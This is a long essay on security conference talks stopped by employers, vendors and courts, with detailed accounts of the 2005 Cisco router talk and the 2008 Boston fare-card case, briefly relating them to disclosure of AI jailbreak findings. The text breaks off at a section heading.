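# Withdrawn and censored security conference talks, and what they imply for publishing dangerous AI findings

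## How security findings are disclosed and how a talk gets stopped

Many security researchers present the weaknesses they find in software, hardware and networks at conferences. For more than twenty years, companies, employers, courts and governments have tried to stop some of those presentations. The best-known disputes were over Cisco's internet routers in 2005 and Boston's transit fare cards in 2008, but dozens of smaller ones have occurred in several countries. People who study AI models now face a similar problem when they find a way to make a model give dangerous help and have to decide how much to publish. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went offline after a report of one such method.

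### From flaw to slide

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Most software bugs are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is working code, or a working procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change the manufacturer ships to remove the flaw, and it protects only the customers who install it. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) credits the vast majority of critical discoveries to outside researchers who examine products on their own initiative, because there are far more of them than any one company could hire.

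Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected party first and publishing later, usually after a fix or a set deadline. An embargo is an agreed delay in publication that ends on a known date or event. The aim is to get the patch to customers before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. An old objection, which FedScoop reported in 2016, is that manufacturers fix some bugs only because they fear the researcher will go public.

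A 2012 case in *Research Threats*, an archive maintained by the disclose.io project, shows the usual sequence and how a vendor's request can stop a talk. Kurt Grutzmacher found flaws in routers sold under the Huawei and H3C names. He reported them in August through US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, and was due to speak in October at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. Days before the talk, Hewlett-Packard, which by then owned H3C, politely asked him to cancel because the patches were not ready. He cancelled, and two days later the company released the patch. *Research Threats* cites this timing as grounds to doubt the company's motive, though a vendor that close to releasing a fix also had a fair reason to ask.

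Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a company about a flaw before publishing it, gives the company time to fix the product but also to object to publication. In 2015 Gianni Gnesa privately warned three makers of surveillance cameras about flaws in their products, then withdrew a conference talk when one of them threatened legal action. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a hypothetical company that is certain to tie researchers up in court for at least three years if they warn it privately, and that will not start on a fix until attackers strike or the public complains. The researchers face no legal risk if they publish without warning. Coordinated disclosure is a poor rule for that company, but researchers seldom know in advance how a company will respond.

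Black Hat (2026) closed submissions for its London conference on 22 July, for talks on 9 and 10 December. That leaves at least 140 days, enough for a ninety-day disclosure deadline to run out. Black Hat could also publish accepted titles and abstracts on its website from 1 August unless the speaker asked it to wait, so a company's lawyers may be able to read about a talk months before it takes place.

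These disclosure practices assume that manufacturers can fix flaws about as fast as researchers report them, and AI makes that doubtful. According to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the vulnerabilities had patches at the time. A researcher from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability-hunting team, chose this subject for a keynote at 44CON (2026), a London security conference, because, in the researcher's view, AI-assisted discovery is changing the assumptions behind most disclosure policies.

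In AI research, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a separate filter. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block, so it looks much like a vulnerability. Capability elicitation uses prompts, tools or further training to find out the most a model can do. It may show only that the model can do something, without revealing a flaw, and then it is unclear what anyone would patch.

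### Two kinds of conference

Black Hat and DEF CON, held in Las Vegas each August, are practitioner conferences, attended largely by people who attack or defend systems for a living. Applicants to speak at Black Hat submit an abstract of 75 to 300 words and a detailed outline, and may add a paper. Applicants also state whether the talk discloses a new vulnerability and, if so, when they told the vendor and whether a patch exists. Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021) describes a review board of nearly 70 security professionals who read submissions under a non-disclosure agreement. Black Hat advertised over 100 "peer-reviewed" talks for its 2026 Las Vegas event, but the reviewers may have had only an abstract and outline to judge.

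USENIX Security is an academic conference that, like the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has other researchers review complete papers and publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to register their names and title a week before the deadline. It also ended major revisions, leaving at most two weeks of "shepherding", in which a reviewer oversees final corrections. Authors also had to include an ethics analysis centered on the people their work might affect, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) describes.

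*Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2026) compared academic and industry security conferences using 9,728 abstracts from ten conferences. The leading academic venues accept between 5 and 20 percent of submissions, while Black Hat and DEF CON report no rate. DEF CON was the only conference where talks about attack outnumbered talks about defence. The study used abstracts because industry speakers' papers and recordings were only sometimes available. Black Hat posts slides, papers and tools after a talk only if the speaker provides them.

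By the time a company objects to an academic paper, a full text exists and several reviewers have read it, but a cancelled practitioner talk may leave only an abstract and some slides on the speaker's laptop.

### Who can stop a talk

Six parties are in a position to stop a presentation, and *Research Threats* has an example for each.

| Who acts | Usual form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's employer | Refuses or withdraws permission to speak | Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, cancelled Barnaby Jack's 2009 Black Hat talk on cash machines after a manufacturer raised concerns. Jack presented the work a year later. |
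| The affected company | Asks for a delay, sends a cease-and-desist letter or threatens to sue | An unnamed vendor threatened to sue over Ralph Langner's 2012 talk on nuclear plant equipment, although plant officials had approved it. |
| A court | Issues a temporary restraining order or an injunction | A US court barred three students from presenting flaws in Boston's fare cards in 2008. |
| A government | Presses the speaker or the employer, or refuses entry to the country | Two weeks before Black Hat 2010, Armorize Technologies withdrew Wayne Huang's talk on Chinese state hacking, citing pressure from Taiwan's government. |
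| The venue | Drops a talk from the programme | An hour before Raphaël Rigo's 2021 talk on Xerox printers, the Infiltrate conference told attendees that it would not happen because of "pending legal action". Rigo gave it that April. |
| The speaker | Withdraws, or agrees to wait | Dillon Beresford cancelled a 2011 talk on industrial control systems after Siemens and the US Department of Homeland Security voiced concerns. He denied that the department had tried to censor him. |

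A court order is the most forceful way to stop a talk. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that a judge grants before the two sides have fully argued the dispute. An injunction lasts longer. Either one is a prior restraint if it bans speech before it happens, and a court is likely to punish a speaker who ignores it.

A cease-and-desist letter is a lawyer's letter that demands someone stop doing something and threatens to sue, but has no legal force of its own. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), in a legal guide for researchers, says legal threats commonly arrive in this form. The law behind the threats varies. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports on interviews with American and British researchers, in which contract law came up most often because terms of service tend to forbid the tests the research involves.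 It was followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks and now has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research.

Getting a company's permission before testing its product would remove much of this risk, but companies often don't give it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had four established researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Of the 53 companies that stayed in the analysis, 15 agreed. University researchers got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20.

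An employer can stop a talk without a court order or a statute by telling its employee not to give it. Some respondents to a survey in *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) said their employer decided to retract because it did not want to fight in court or risk having to. Employees can refuse, but they may have to give up their jobs. Michael Lynn resigned from his company in 2005 to give the Cisco talk.

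Venues can stop a talk by withdrawing their acceptance. In its 2021 terms, Black Hat reserved the right "to rescind an accepted submission without reason", although it also offered speakers free legal advice from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Other organisers filter talks at submission. MEACS, one of the communities that run sessions at DEF CON 34, tells applicants in its *Call for Speakers* not to submit anything under a non-disclosure agreement or embargo that they cannot clear before the event.

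An agreed delay can be the mildest of these outcomes, provided both sides know when it ends, as with an embargo that lasts until the patch ships. A speaker who promises to hold back until the company is comfortable gives the company a veto, because that delay can last forever.

In practice several parties can be involved in stopping a talk, and the one who announces the cancellation is often not the one who wanted it. Shortly before the SyScan conference in 2015, Rigo cancelled a different talk, about the security company Blue Coat. The conference's founder said that Blue Coat had applied some form of pressure and had asked him to pass it on to Rigo. Rigo's employer then said it was working with Blue Coat to share the findings jointly. All four had a hand in the cancellation, there was no public court filing, and Blue Coat never explained what the pressure was. Rigo gave the talk months later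 at two other conferences.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a full count of stopped talks. The available evidence comes from surveys about legal threats of every kind, and the results vary a good deal with who answers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues wrote to 1,369 people active on vulnerability mailing lists and got 110 usable answers. Of those, 22 percent had received a legal threat over their research, and two people had been defendants in court. About half had feared legal action, and just over half of that group had changed or dropped a project because of it. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026, 52 percent of 90 researchers had received a legal threat. The figure was 69 percent when the survey's journalists and threats to employers were also counted. Doe and Whittaker recruited respondents through their own newsletter and website and through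 social media, which probably made people who had been threatened more likely to answer, so the gap between 22 and 52 percent is weak evidence that threats have become more common.

Doe and Whittaker found that 63 percent of respondents who had received a legal threat neither retracted nor changed their work. The rest may have done so, and none of these figures is specific to conference talks.

Interviews come closer. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents spanning three decades, as well as eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. One researcher told them, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Such interviews show that researchers pull talks and how it feels, but not how often it happens. Even the lawyers, some of whom had helped hundreds of researchers, said they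 lacked a complete picture.

The closest thing to a public record is *Research Threats*, a list of legal threats against security researchers. In July 2026 it had 75 confirmed incidents, the earliest from 2000. Brian Martin, known as Jericho, began the list in 2009 on the website attrition.org so that researchers could avoid companies that made such threats, he told The Daily Swig. The disclose.io project built its version on that list, and attrition.org stopped updating its own in May 2021. About one in five of the 75 entries concerns a conference talk, paper or training course. Most of the rest concern bug reports, blog posts, videos or arrests. A separate table lists ten cancelled talks, some of which involved no threat, and has no entries after October 2012.

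The archive lists three cancelled conference talks from 2014 to 2022, none of them at Black Hat or DEF CON. By Walter and colleagues' count, those two events averaged 252 and 92 talks a year over the same period, so cancellation looks very rare in the archive. But the archive probably misses many legal threats. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 59 of 112 respondents had received at least one, and the total passes 120 even if each person is counted at the bottom of the range they ticked. A few of those may be the same threat reported by two colleagues, but the total is still higher than the number the archive has gathered from everywhere in 26 years.

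In *disclose.io/threats*, a post about their method, the maintainers explain that they include only cases that became public in some form, and that a researcher cannot talk while a threat is live, a non-disclosure agreement is in force or a settlement forbids criticism. They add financial pressure only where someone can document it. So the archive contains many public disputes in which the researcher posted the letter, reporters covered it and, quite often, the company backed down. A threat that silences the researcher completely leaves nothing to record. One respondent to Gamero-Garrido and colleagues wrote "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and others had destroyed notes or removed files. The archive therefore probably makes threats look rarer and less effective than they are.

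Reporters sometimes make the opposite mistake and describe a legal threat where there was none, and the maintainers keep the table of cancelled talks partly to clear up such cases. The press first reported that legal threats had stopped Raoul Chiesa's 2010 talk on cash machines. Chiesa said there had been none, and some in the industry took it for a publicity stunt. But omissions are surely the larger problem. The organiser of the 2012 conference where Langner was due to speak said that two talks had been cancelled there, but the archive lists only Langner's.

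## Pressure through an employer: the Cisco router talk of 2005

Michael Lynn worked at Internet Security Systems (ISS), an Atlanta company that sold network protection and paid researchers to look for flaws in other companies' products. In July 2005 he was due to speak at Black Hat in Las Vegas about Cisco, the leading maker of routers, which pass internet traffic between networks. ISS cancelled the talk two days beforehand at Cisco's request. Lynn resigned and gave it anyway, and by the following afternoon he and Black Hat had agreed to a permanent injunction. Almost all accounts of the months before the talk come from people on one side or the other of the dispute.

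### An assignment from ISS

Lynn told Zetter (2005), in the Wired News interview *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*, that the research had been the idea of his employer, ISS. On 26 January Cisco announced a flaw in IOS, the operating system on its routers. Certain packets sent with IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, could make a router restart. ISS asked Cisco for details so it could protect its own customers. Cisco refused, so ISS told Lynn to take IOS apart and find the flaw himself. He worked through the night and found a different one that looked much worse, because an attacker could use it to run code on the router. Cisco answered that nobody could do that on IOS. ISS's managers were annoyed and made it Lynn's job to prove Cisco wrong.

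By Lynn's account, Cisco had found the same bug about two weeks before he did. Cisco fixed it in April, according to CIO's *Leaked Cisco slides pulled after legal threats*, and began removing old versions of IOS from its download site the same month. On 14 June a Cisco customer advocate and an IOS designer visited ISS in Atlanta, where Lynn showed them the attack.

ISS also submitted the talk to Black Hat. Lynn said that ISS managers at one point wanted to give the working exploit to their sales engineers and penetration testers, partly to embarrass Cisco. He resigned over this about a month before the conference and returned when ISS let him decide who could see the exploit. If his account is right, ISS had been more willing than Lynn to share the material it later sued to keep secret.

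### What Lynn showed and what he held back

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than will fit, overwriting whatever lies next to it. Lynn's attack used an overflow in the heap, the pool of memory that a program draws on as it runs. IOS has a process called Check Heaps that constantly looks for such damage and restarts the router when it finds any, so the prevailing view was that an overflow could crash a Cisco router but not give an attacker control of it. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005) reports that Lynn disabled that check and then used an older trick to make the router run his code. This gave him the shell, the command interface that controls the whole device.

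Lynn demonstrated the attack at Black Hat but did not release the exploit. Schneier (2005), in *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, noted that Lynn had blacked out the critical code on his slides. Lynn's lawyer, Jennifer Granick, wrote that Cisco employees who vetted the material could not build an exploit from it. She was relying on Lynn's account, and in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005) she calls herself "clearly partisan". A more detached assessment supports this. *More Cisco/Blackhat*, a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry for network administrators, judged that most of the techniques were already known and that the talk had made them easier to understand.

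The demonstrated bug was fairly modest. Cisco (2005) said in an advisory two days after the talk that it affected only routers configured for IPv6 and that an attacker had to be on the same local network segment. Installing the fixed software protected a router from it.

Lynn's technique was harder to deal with because it could work with other heap overflows in IOS, including undiscovered ones. Administrators who had put off fixing a bug because it could only crash a router now had to assume that it might let someone take the router over. Cisco (2005) addressed the technique in a second advisory on 2 November, which covered all earlier IOS releases. The fix added checks on the system timers that an attacker could use to run code after an overflow. Cisco offered no alternative to upgrading, and said only that the checks should make such attacks less likely to succeed.

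Cisco had something to gain from a delay. It had fixed the flaw itself in April, as accounts sympathetic to Lynn tend to stress, but protection against the technique arrived more than three months after the talk.

Lynn worried about the next version of IOS, then in testing. Attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular router, but Lynn believed that one exploit would work on every router running the new version. That would make possible a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A worm could damage the routers' hardware and bring down the network that Cisco would need to distribute a patch. Owners seldom updated their routers because they thought nothing could go wrong with them, and Lynn wanted to change that before the new version came out.

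### How the talk came off the programme

Lynn said Cisco took the talk seriously only when it saw the listing on Black Hat's website. Accounts of what happened next are hard to reconcile. A Cisco spokesperson said Cisco and ISS had decided in early July that Lynn should not give the talk. Lynn said that two weeks before the conference Cisco was still thinking of joining him on stage, and that ISS's chief executive had recently taken him for a beer and praised the talk. Neel Mehta, another ISS researcher, told eWeek that Cisco had contacted ISS only the week before, and that the companies had agreed to cancel the talk or scale it back to give Cisco more time to make IOS "immune".

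Lynn said that in the end he had to remove every mention of reverse engineering (figuring out how a product works by taking it apart) or cancel the talk, and that ISS would fire him if he did neither. Cisco wanted him to wait a year, until the new version of IOS was ready. He asked his managers whether Cisco was threatening them, and they said no. He thought the companies were trading favours.

That is plausible, since ISS depended on companies like Cisco for early information about flaws, and the affair had begun when Cisco withheld some. Cisco had little direct power over Lynn, but ISS could order him not to speak.

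ISS withdrew the talk on Monday 25 July. Before the conference opened on Wednesday, people sent by Cisco cut Lynn's slides out of the printed proceedings. eWeek reported that they removed 20 pages, while The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) reported ten. The organisers also held back the roughly 2,000 conference CDs, which contained the slides.

Lynn told ISS and the organisers that he would comply and speak about internet telephony instead. He admitted the next day that he had deceived them. Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* quotes a press account that says the audience booed at the new topic. Lynn then asked "Who wants to hear about Cisco?", announced that he had quit and gave the talk he had prepared.

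### The lawsuit and the agreed injunction

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat that same day in the federal court for the Northern District of California and asked for a temporary restraining order. ISS claimed copyright in the slides as work made by an employee, and said that Lynn had broken a non-disclosure agreement. Cisco claimed copyright in the snippets of its code on the slides. It also accused Lynn of misusing its trade secrets, the claim that interested lawyers most.

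The companies invoked California law, which defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Princeton CITP's blog post *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret* reconstructs Cisco's argument. Cisco ships IOS as machine code, the form a processor runs, and customers accept a licence that forbids them to disassemble it into a form people can read. ISS had accepted that licence. Someone disassembled the code anyway, and Lynn presented the results knowing this.

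One obvious difficulty is that Cisco sold the supposed secret to anybody who bought a router. Granick raised two more. Under the California statute, reverse engineering alone is not an improper way to learn a secret. And customers who accepted the licence promised not to disassemble the code but did not promise to keep anything confidential, so she argued that breaking the licence was at most a breach of contract. Lee Bromberg, an intellectual-property lawyer, was less dismissive, telling Messmer (2005), in *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord*, that reverse engineering is legal in itself, but that a non-disclosure agreement, an employment contract or clicking "yes" on a licence can create a duty not to do it.

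The trade-secret claim was also awkward for ISS, one of the two companies bringing the suit. ISS had accepted the licence and its employee had done the work on its instructions, so it was the first wrongdoer under Cisco's theory.

ISS's claims look stronger to me on paper than Cisco's, because Lynn had done the work as an employee and had signed an agreement about it. But Granick pointed out that the complaint did not identify any ISS secret. Jeff Moss, who ran Black Hat, wrote that ISS had granted the conference rights in the material two months before the event and that ISS's marketing staff had approved the presentation three times.

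eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005) reported that the companies had obtained a temporary restraining order. By Granick's account, however, the two sides told the judge on Thursday morning that they were close to a deal, and he never heard the request. They negotiated until the afternoon, and the judge then entered the injunction they had written. No judge therefore decided whether a permanent ban on a truthful talk was compatible with the First Amendment, a question that came up again in the Boston case three years later.

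Lynn and Black Hat agreed not to distribute the presentation, the video or the disassembled code. Lynn also had to hand over his materials, name anyone he had given the information to, and stay silent about the work at DEF CON, which followed Black Hat. In return, Cisco and ISS would drop the suit. Granick told The Register that Lynn did not fight because "Cisco has a gazillion dollars and he is an unemployed guy." She also wrote that he was willing to do most of what he agreed to anyway.

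Lynn could still study Cisco products lawfully, but the injunction, as Messmer quotes it, barred him from "unlawfully" disassembling Cisco code. The parties had just spent a day disagreeing about whether disassembly in breach of a licence was unlawful, and the settlement did not resolve this, so Lynn could not have been sure what he was allowed to do next.

A few hours after the settlement, two FBI agents came to the conference at the request of the bureau's Atlanta office to ask about the talk. Lawyers for Cisco and ISS told Granick that they had not known about the investigation. On 8 August, she wrote in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005) that there were no criminal charges and that she was confident there never would be.

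### The substitute talk

Cisco and ISS maintained that they had never wanted to hide the flaw. They said they had prepared another talk on it, without Cisco's code or pointers that would help an attacker, and that Black Hat would not let them give it. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (Cisco, 2005), Cisco emphasised that the court's order mentioned this offer. The order did so only because the two companies had insisted on recording it as an agreement between themselves. Granick never saw the substitute talk and believed that Lynn had not seen it either.

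As Granick understood it, Black Hat had given the slot to Lynn. He could change his subject, but the conference would not give his place to Cisco because the original talk had been about Cisco's product. I think that was a sound rule for a conference that promised its audience vendor-neutral information. Its drawback is that the substitute talk might have warned router owners with less risk. There is no way to tell, since nobody outside the two companies seems to have seen it.

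### The slides get out

Within a few hours of the settlement, someone using the name Larry Blumenthal posted a copy of the slides to Full Disclosure, a security mailing list, and other websites copied the file. CRN's *Cisco Threatens Web Site That Leaked Exploit Presentation* reported that this set still had the ISS logo, which Lynn had removed before speaking. It was an earlier draft that apparently lacked the black boxes he had put over the code. The injunction therefore bound Lynn, who had censored his slides, but not the people sharing this apparently more revealing version.

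The material could have leaked from the printed proceedings and CDs, which had contained the draft, or from Black Hat's web server, where the presentation had been left by mistake. Cisco's general counsel found out about the web copy on Friday and warned Granick to prepare for a possible contempt hearing. Black Hat's lawyer persuaded the companies that leaving it online was an accident.

The companies then turned to the websites that hosted the slides. Richard Forno, a security consultant, had posted them on his site. On Friday evening he received a cease-and-desist letter from ISS's lawyers and took the slides down (*ISS serves takedown notice for Cisco briefing*, Forno, 2005). A few hours later Jericho, who later started the list behind *Research Threats*, forwarded Forno's message to his own mailing list. He added a link to a copy on Cryptome, a site that publishes suppressed documents,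 and advised readers to get it "while you still can". Cryptome's administrator told McMillan and McCarthy (2005), in *Legal threats continue over Lynn presentation slides*, that its policy was to ignore such threats. A Cisco spokesman told them that the letters came from ISS alone. By 3 August Schneier could link to more than a dozen copies.

The legal action also gave people a reason to repeat the work. On the Saturday after the talk, about half a dozen researchers at DEF CON tried to reproduce Lynn's attack on two Cisco routers. LinuxSecurity (2005) reported that they saw this as the logical result of Cisco's attempt to censor him. The torn pages and the lawsuit almost certainly brought the talk a much larger audience. Forno and Schneier both argued that almost nobody would have noticed it if the companies had left it alone, but that is probably too strong, since a live takeover of the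 internet's most common router would have drawn some attention at any security conference.

### Was the talk dangerous, and was it needed?

Cisco said it objected to how Lynn had released the information, which it considered "not in the best interest of protecting the Internet." Lynn said router owners had to know that attackers could take over their machines, and that he did not think waiting a year served the nation's interests.

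The strongest evidence against Cisco is that other people had given similar talks. Felix Lindner, a researcher known as FX, presented work on exploiting IOS at Black Hat in 2002 and extended it to heap overflows in 2003. He also published an article and an exploit for an older version of IOS. In *Mike Lynn Settles*, a TaoSecurity blogger who had been in the audience in 2003 noted that nothing bad had happened to FX, and wondered whether Lynn's mistake was to work for a security company that dealt with Cisco. The cases also differ in that FX's published exploit was for old software, and Moss argued that Lynn was the first to show that an attacker could take over IOS routers reliably. Still, the general idea had been public for three years, and it is hard to see why repeating it should have endangered the internet.

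Two weeks after ISS sued Lynn, ISS's chief technology officer, Chris Rouland, emailed FX to ask for his IOS attack code or details of it. FX (2005) published the request in *ISS vs. Cisco* and replied that the material had been on his group's website since 2002. He found it odd that ISS needed the material when Lynn was supposed to be handing over his own work.

The attacks that Cisco warned of do not seem to have followed. In November Cisco said it knew of no malicious use. Four years after the talk, Lindner (2009), in *Router Exploitation*, told a Black Hat audience that the security community had recorded no notable incidents, and that the publicised attacks on routers had relied on configuration errors, insiders or trivial bugs. He thought successful attacks were unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because IOS is so fragile. This is decent evidence that the talk did little damage, but the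 talk may also have helped prevent attacks by pushing owners to patch. The lack of recorded attacks also counts against Lynn's more alarming forecasts, such as a "digital Pearl Harbor". Lynn believed that Chinese hackers were already working on the same problem, but he based that on web searches. Others have since tried to measure how often attackers independently find what a researcher is holding back.

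Lynn's claim that owners needed to know is better supported. Cisco had released fixed software in April, but its advisory lists 27 July, the day of the talk, as the date the vulnerability became public. So for three months customers could download the fix without clear notice that it closed a hole that might let someone take over the router. Cisco published that notice two days after Lynn spoke. It also attributed the November protections to continued research related to his demonstration. Moss wrote that owners had patched thousands of routers because of the talk, though he gave no source for the number and had been a defendant in the case.

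Marc Maiffret of eEye Digital Security, a rival research company, predicted that researchers would stop reporting flaws to Cisco, but at least one, FX, did not stop. In the message that embarrassed ISS, he also praised Cisco's security team and said he would publish advisories only after Cisco had released fixes.

### What Black Hat could and could not do

Black Hat had more control over the conference materials than over the speaker. Before the conference, Moss took down an issue of its online newsletter at the request of Lynn and ISS, and he let Cisco remove the printed slides and hold back the CDs. He wrote in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (Moss, 2005) that ISS had been sending him conflicting signals, and that he could not properly evaluate the companies' legal claims while running the largest Black Hat to date. Any venue that faces a legal demand in its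 opening week is vulnerable in this way, because the company arrives with lawyers and a prepared position while the organisers are busy running the event, and complying is the easiest course.

The organisers could in principle have cut Lynn off once he was on stage, but Moss thought policing speakers was unworkable. He asked whether he should keep people at the edge of each stage "with a hook" for anyone who strayed from their printed materials. He said Black Hat would go on choosing speakers as it always had.

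The injunction barred Black Hat from releasing its own video of the talk and required it to let the companies wipe its copies of everything connected with Lynn. Black Hat dealt with lawyers for more than three months before Cisco and ISS dismissed the suit. By November, Moss said he could live with the ban because Black Hat no longer had anything to publish.

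## A court order in the United States: the Boston transit talk of 2008

Unlike Michael Lynn, who agreed to the injunction against him in 2005, the speakers in this case opposed the ban a judge imposed on them. On Friday 8 August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), Boston's public transit agency, sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over a talk they were due to give at DEF CON that Sunday. On Saturday a federal judge forbade them to give out information that would help anyone attack the fare system, and they cancelled the talk. A second judge lifted the ban on 19 August.

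The ban was a temporary restraining order, limited to ten days, which the first judge granted after one hearing at less than a day's notice. Press reports often call it an injunction, as *Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers* (Claburn, 2008) does, and the judge himself used both terms. The MBTA also asked for an injunction lasting about five months, but lost.

### A class project

Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan, Alessandro Chiesa and a fourth student began the work in spring 2008 as the final project for a course in computer and network security. Their professor was Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption algorithm, and they got an A. Nobody told the MBTA about it at the time, according to *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

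Passengers in Boston paid with a CharlieTicket, which had a magnetic stripe, or a CharlieCard, a smartcard that the gates read by radio. The students found that the ticket stored its balance on the stripe, so someone with a stripe writer could copy a ticket or change its balance. The main obstacle was a checksum, a number calculated from the other data on the stripe so that machines can detect changes, but the students worked out how to calculate it. A $200 device could then load a ticket with up to $655.36, according to The Tech's *Students' Subway Security Talk Canceled by Court Order* (2008).

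The students made much less progress on the CharlieCard, which used the MIFARE Classic chip. A Dutch court ruled that summer on research into the same family of cards. The conference programme advertised "several attacks to completely break" the CharlieCard, but the MBTA later concluded that the students had not compromised it. Their lawyer told the court that they had only theoretical ideas about its weaknesses.

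Anderson had submitted the talk in May, promising demonstrations and new software. The programme entry began "Want free subway rides for life?" One slide warned that the attacks were "very illegal!" and another said that the talk was not evidence in court, "(hopefully)". One of the students' lawyers later dismissed this language as puffery by 20-year-olds, but the MBTA quoted it repeatedly, and it damaged the students' case before the first judge.

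### Ten days' warning

In late July the students asked Rivest to help them reach the MBTA. Before he did, a supplier saw the talk listed in the programme and alerted the MBTA on 30 July. The next day Anderson asked DEF CON whether he could still change some slides. According to the MBTA's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion to Convert Temporary Restraining Order* (2008), the organisers had already burned the slides onto the conference CDs and could only offer to let him cancel. He replied that the talk would probably be all right because the slides left out "a couple of key details".

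On 4 August Rivest and the students met Richard Sullivan, a detective sergeant in the MBTA's police, who brought an FBI agent. The students said they would hold back what an attacker would need. Sullivan asked for a written summary within two weeks and told them they would not face prosecution. He later swore that he and the agent had been "comfortable and confident" that the students would keep their word, and that he and the agent had told this to Joseph Kelley, an MBTA manager. The MBTA left this out of the first statement by Sullivan that it gave the court. It filed the fuller statement six days after the restraining order, and the students' lawyers emphasized the omission in Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (2008).

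Kelley still wanted to see the slides, and according to *Supplemental Declaration of Joseph Kelley*, he asked Rivest for them on 6 August. Rivest said the students would email them, but Kelley received nothing. MIT's lawyer told the court that Rivest had passed on a message but was not the students' agent. The students' lawyers said they had heard only that the MBTA wanted the written report sooner.

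They sent the report on Friday afternoon, about when the MBTA was filing its suit. Anderson agreed to send the slides too, then withdrew the offer that evening on the advice of his new lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). People at the conference had had the slides since Thursday. The MBTA got them at 4:38 on Saturday morning, a few hours before the hearing.

Neither side handled the disclosure well. The students had known about the ticket's flaws since the spring but gave the MBTA at most ten days' notice. Phil Zimmermann, a security expert, told The Tech that researchers traditionally allow at least a month, and more for hardware. Dan Kaminsky, who had recently found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, agreed that the students could have been more graceful, but he thought the MBTA should have just asked for more time.

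### The MBTA's argument, step by step

The MBTA claimed, among other things, that the students had taken free rides and that MIT had supervised them negligently. The emergency order depended on its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a federal court could not hear the case without a federal claim. The provision it relied on applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization.

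The MBTA outlined its case in the MBTA's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* and filled it in on 14 August in the MBTA's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Cross Motion for Reconsideration* (2008). The argument has six premises:

1. Fare gates and ticket machines are computers. They are also "protected" ones, because the MBTA runs trains into Rhode Island and so uses them in interstate commerce.
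2. A talk transmits information. The MBTA cited a dictionary in which one meaning of "transmit" is to communicate, as with news.
3. Forged tickets damage the system. The statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information, and the MBTA counted its ability to collect fares.
4. The students would cause the damage on purpose, since their slides admitted that the attacks were illegal.
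5. It does not matter that someone in the audience would do the forging. A person who emails a virus is guilty even though the victim opens the attachment.
6. The loss would pass the statute's $5,000 minimum, because CharlieCards alone brought in about $475,000 every weekday.

Douglas Woodlock, the duty judge that weekend, went through the statute with the lawyers on Saturday, as recorded in the U.S. District Court's *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008). Jennifer Granick, who had represented Lynn in the Cisco case and now worked for the EFF, spoke for the students by telephone. When she said she could not tell what the alleged transmission was, Woodlock answered, "It's the talk, right now it's the talk tomorrow." Granick argued that the MBTA had to show a loss that had already happened. Woodlock took no position on whether there had been one, and said that the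 purpose of an injunction was to prevent loss. He rejected the MBTA's claim that lost fares threatened public health and safety, but he accepted a link to national security because the MBTA's security cameras, expanded with Homeland Security money, ran on the same network as the fare machines.

Granick argued both that the talk was original research and that almost everything in it was already public, which Woodlock summed up as "nothing new except what's new and what's new isn't new". She had also told him that the slides contained everything of substance, and then had to explain that the students planned to give a demonstration with a forged ticket and release software. She said the software consisted of general tools for reading cards, and that nobody could use it to forge a ticket without the checksum. Woodlock thought even incomplete research would show hackers where to look. He also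 found that the students had not given the MBTA everything it needed to protect itself, contrary to what he understood to be good industry practice.

### Why the students did not speak

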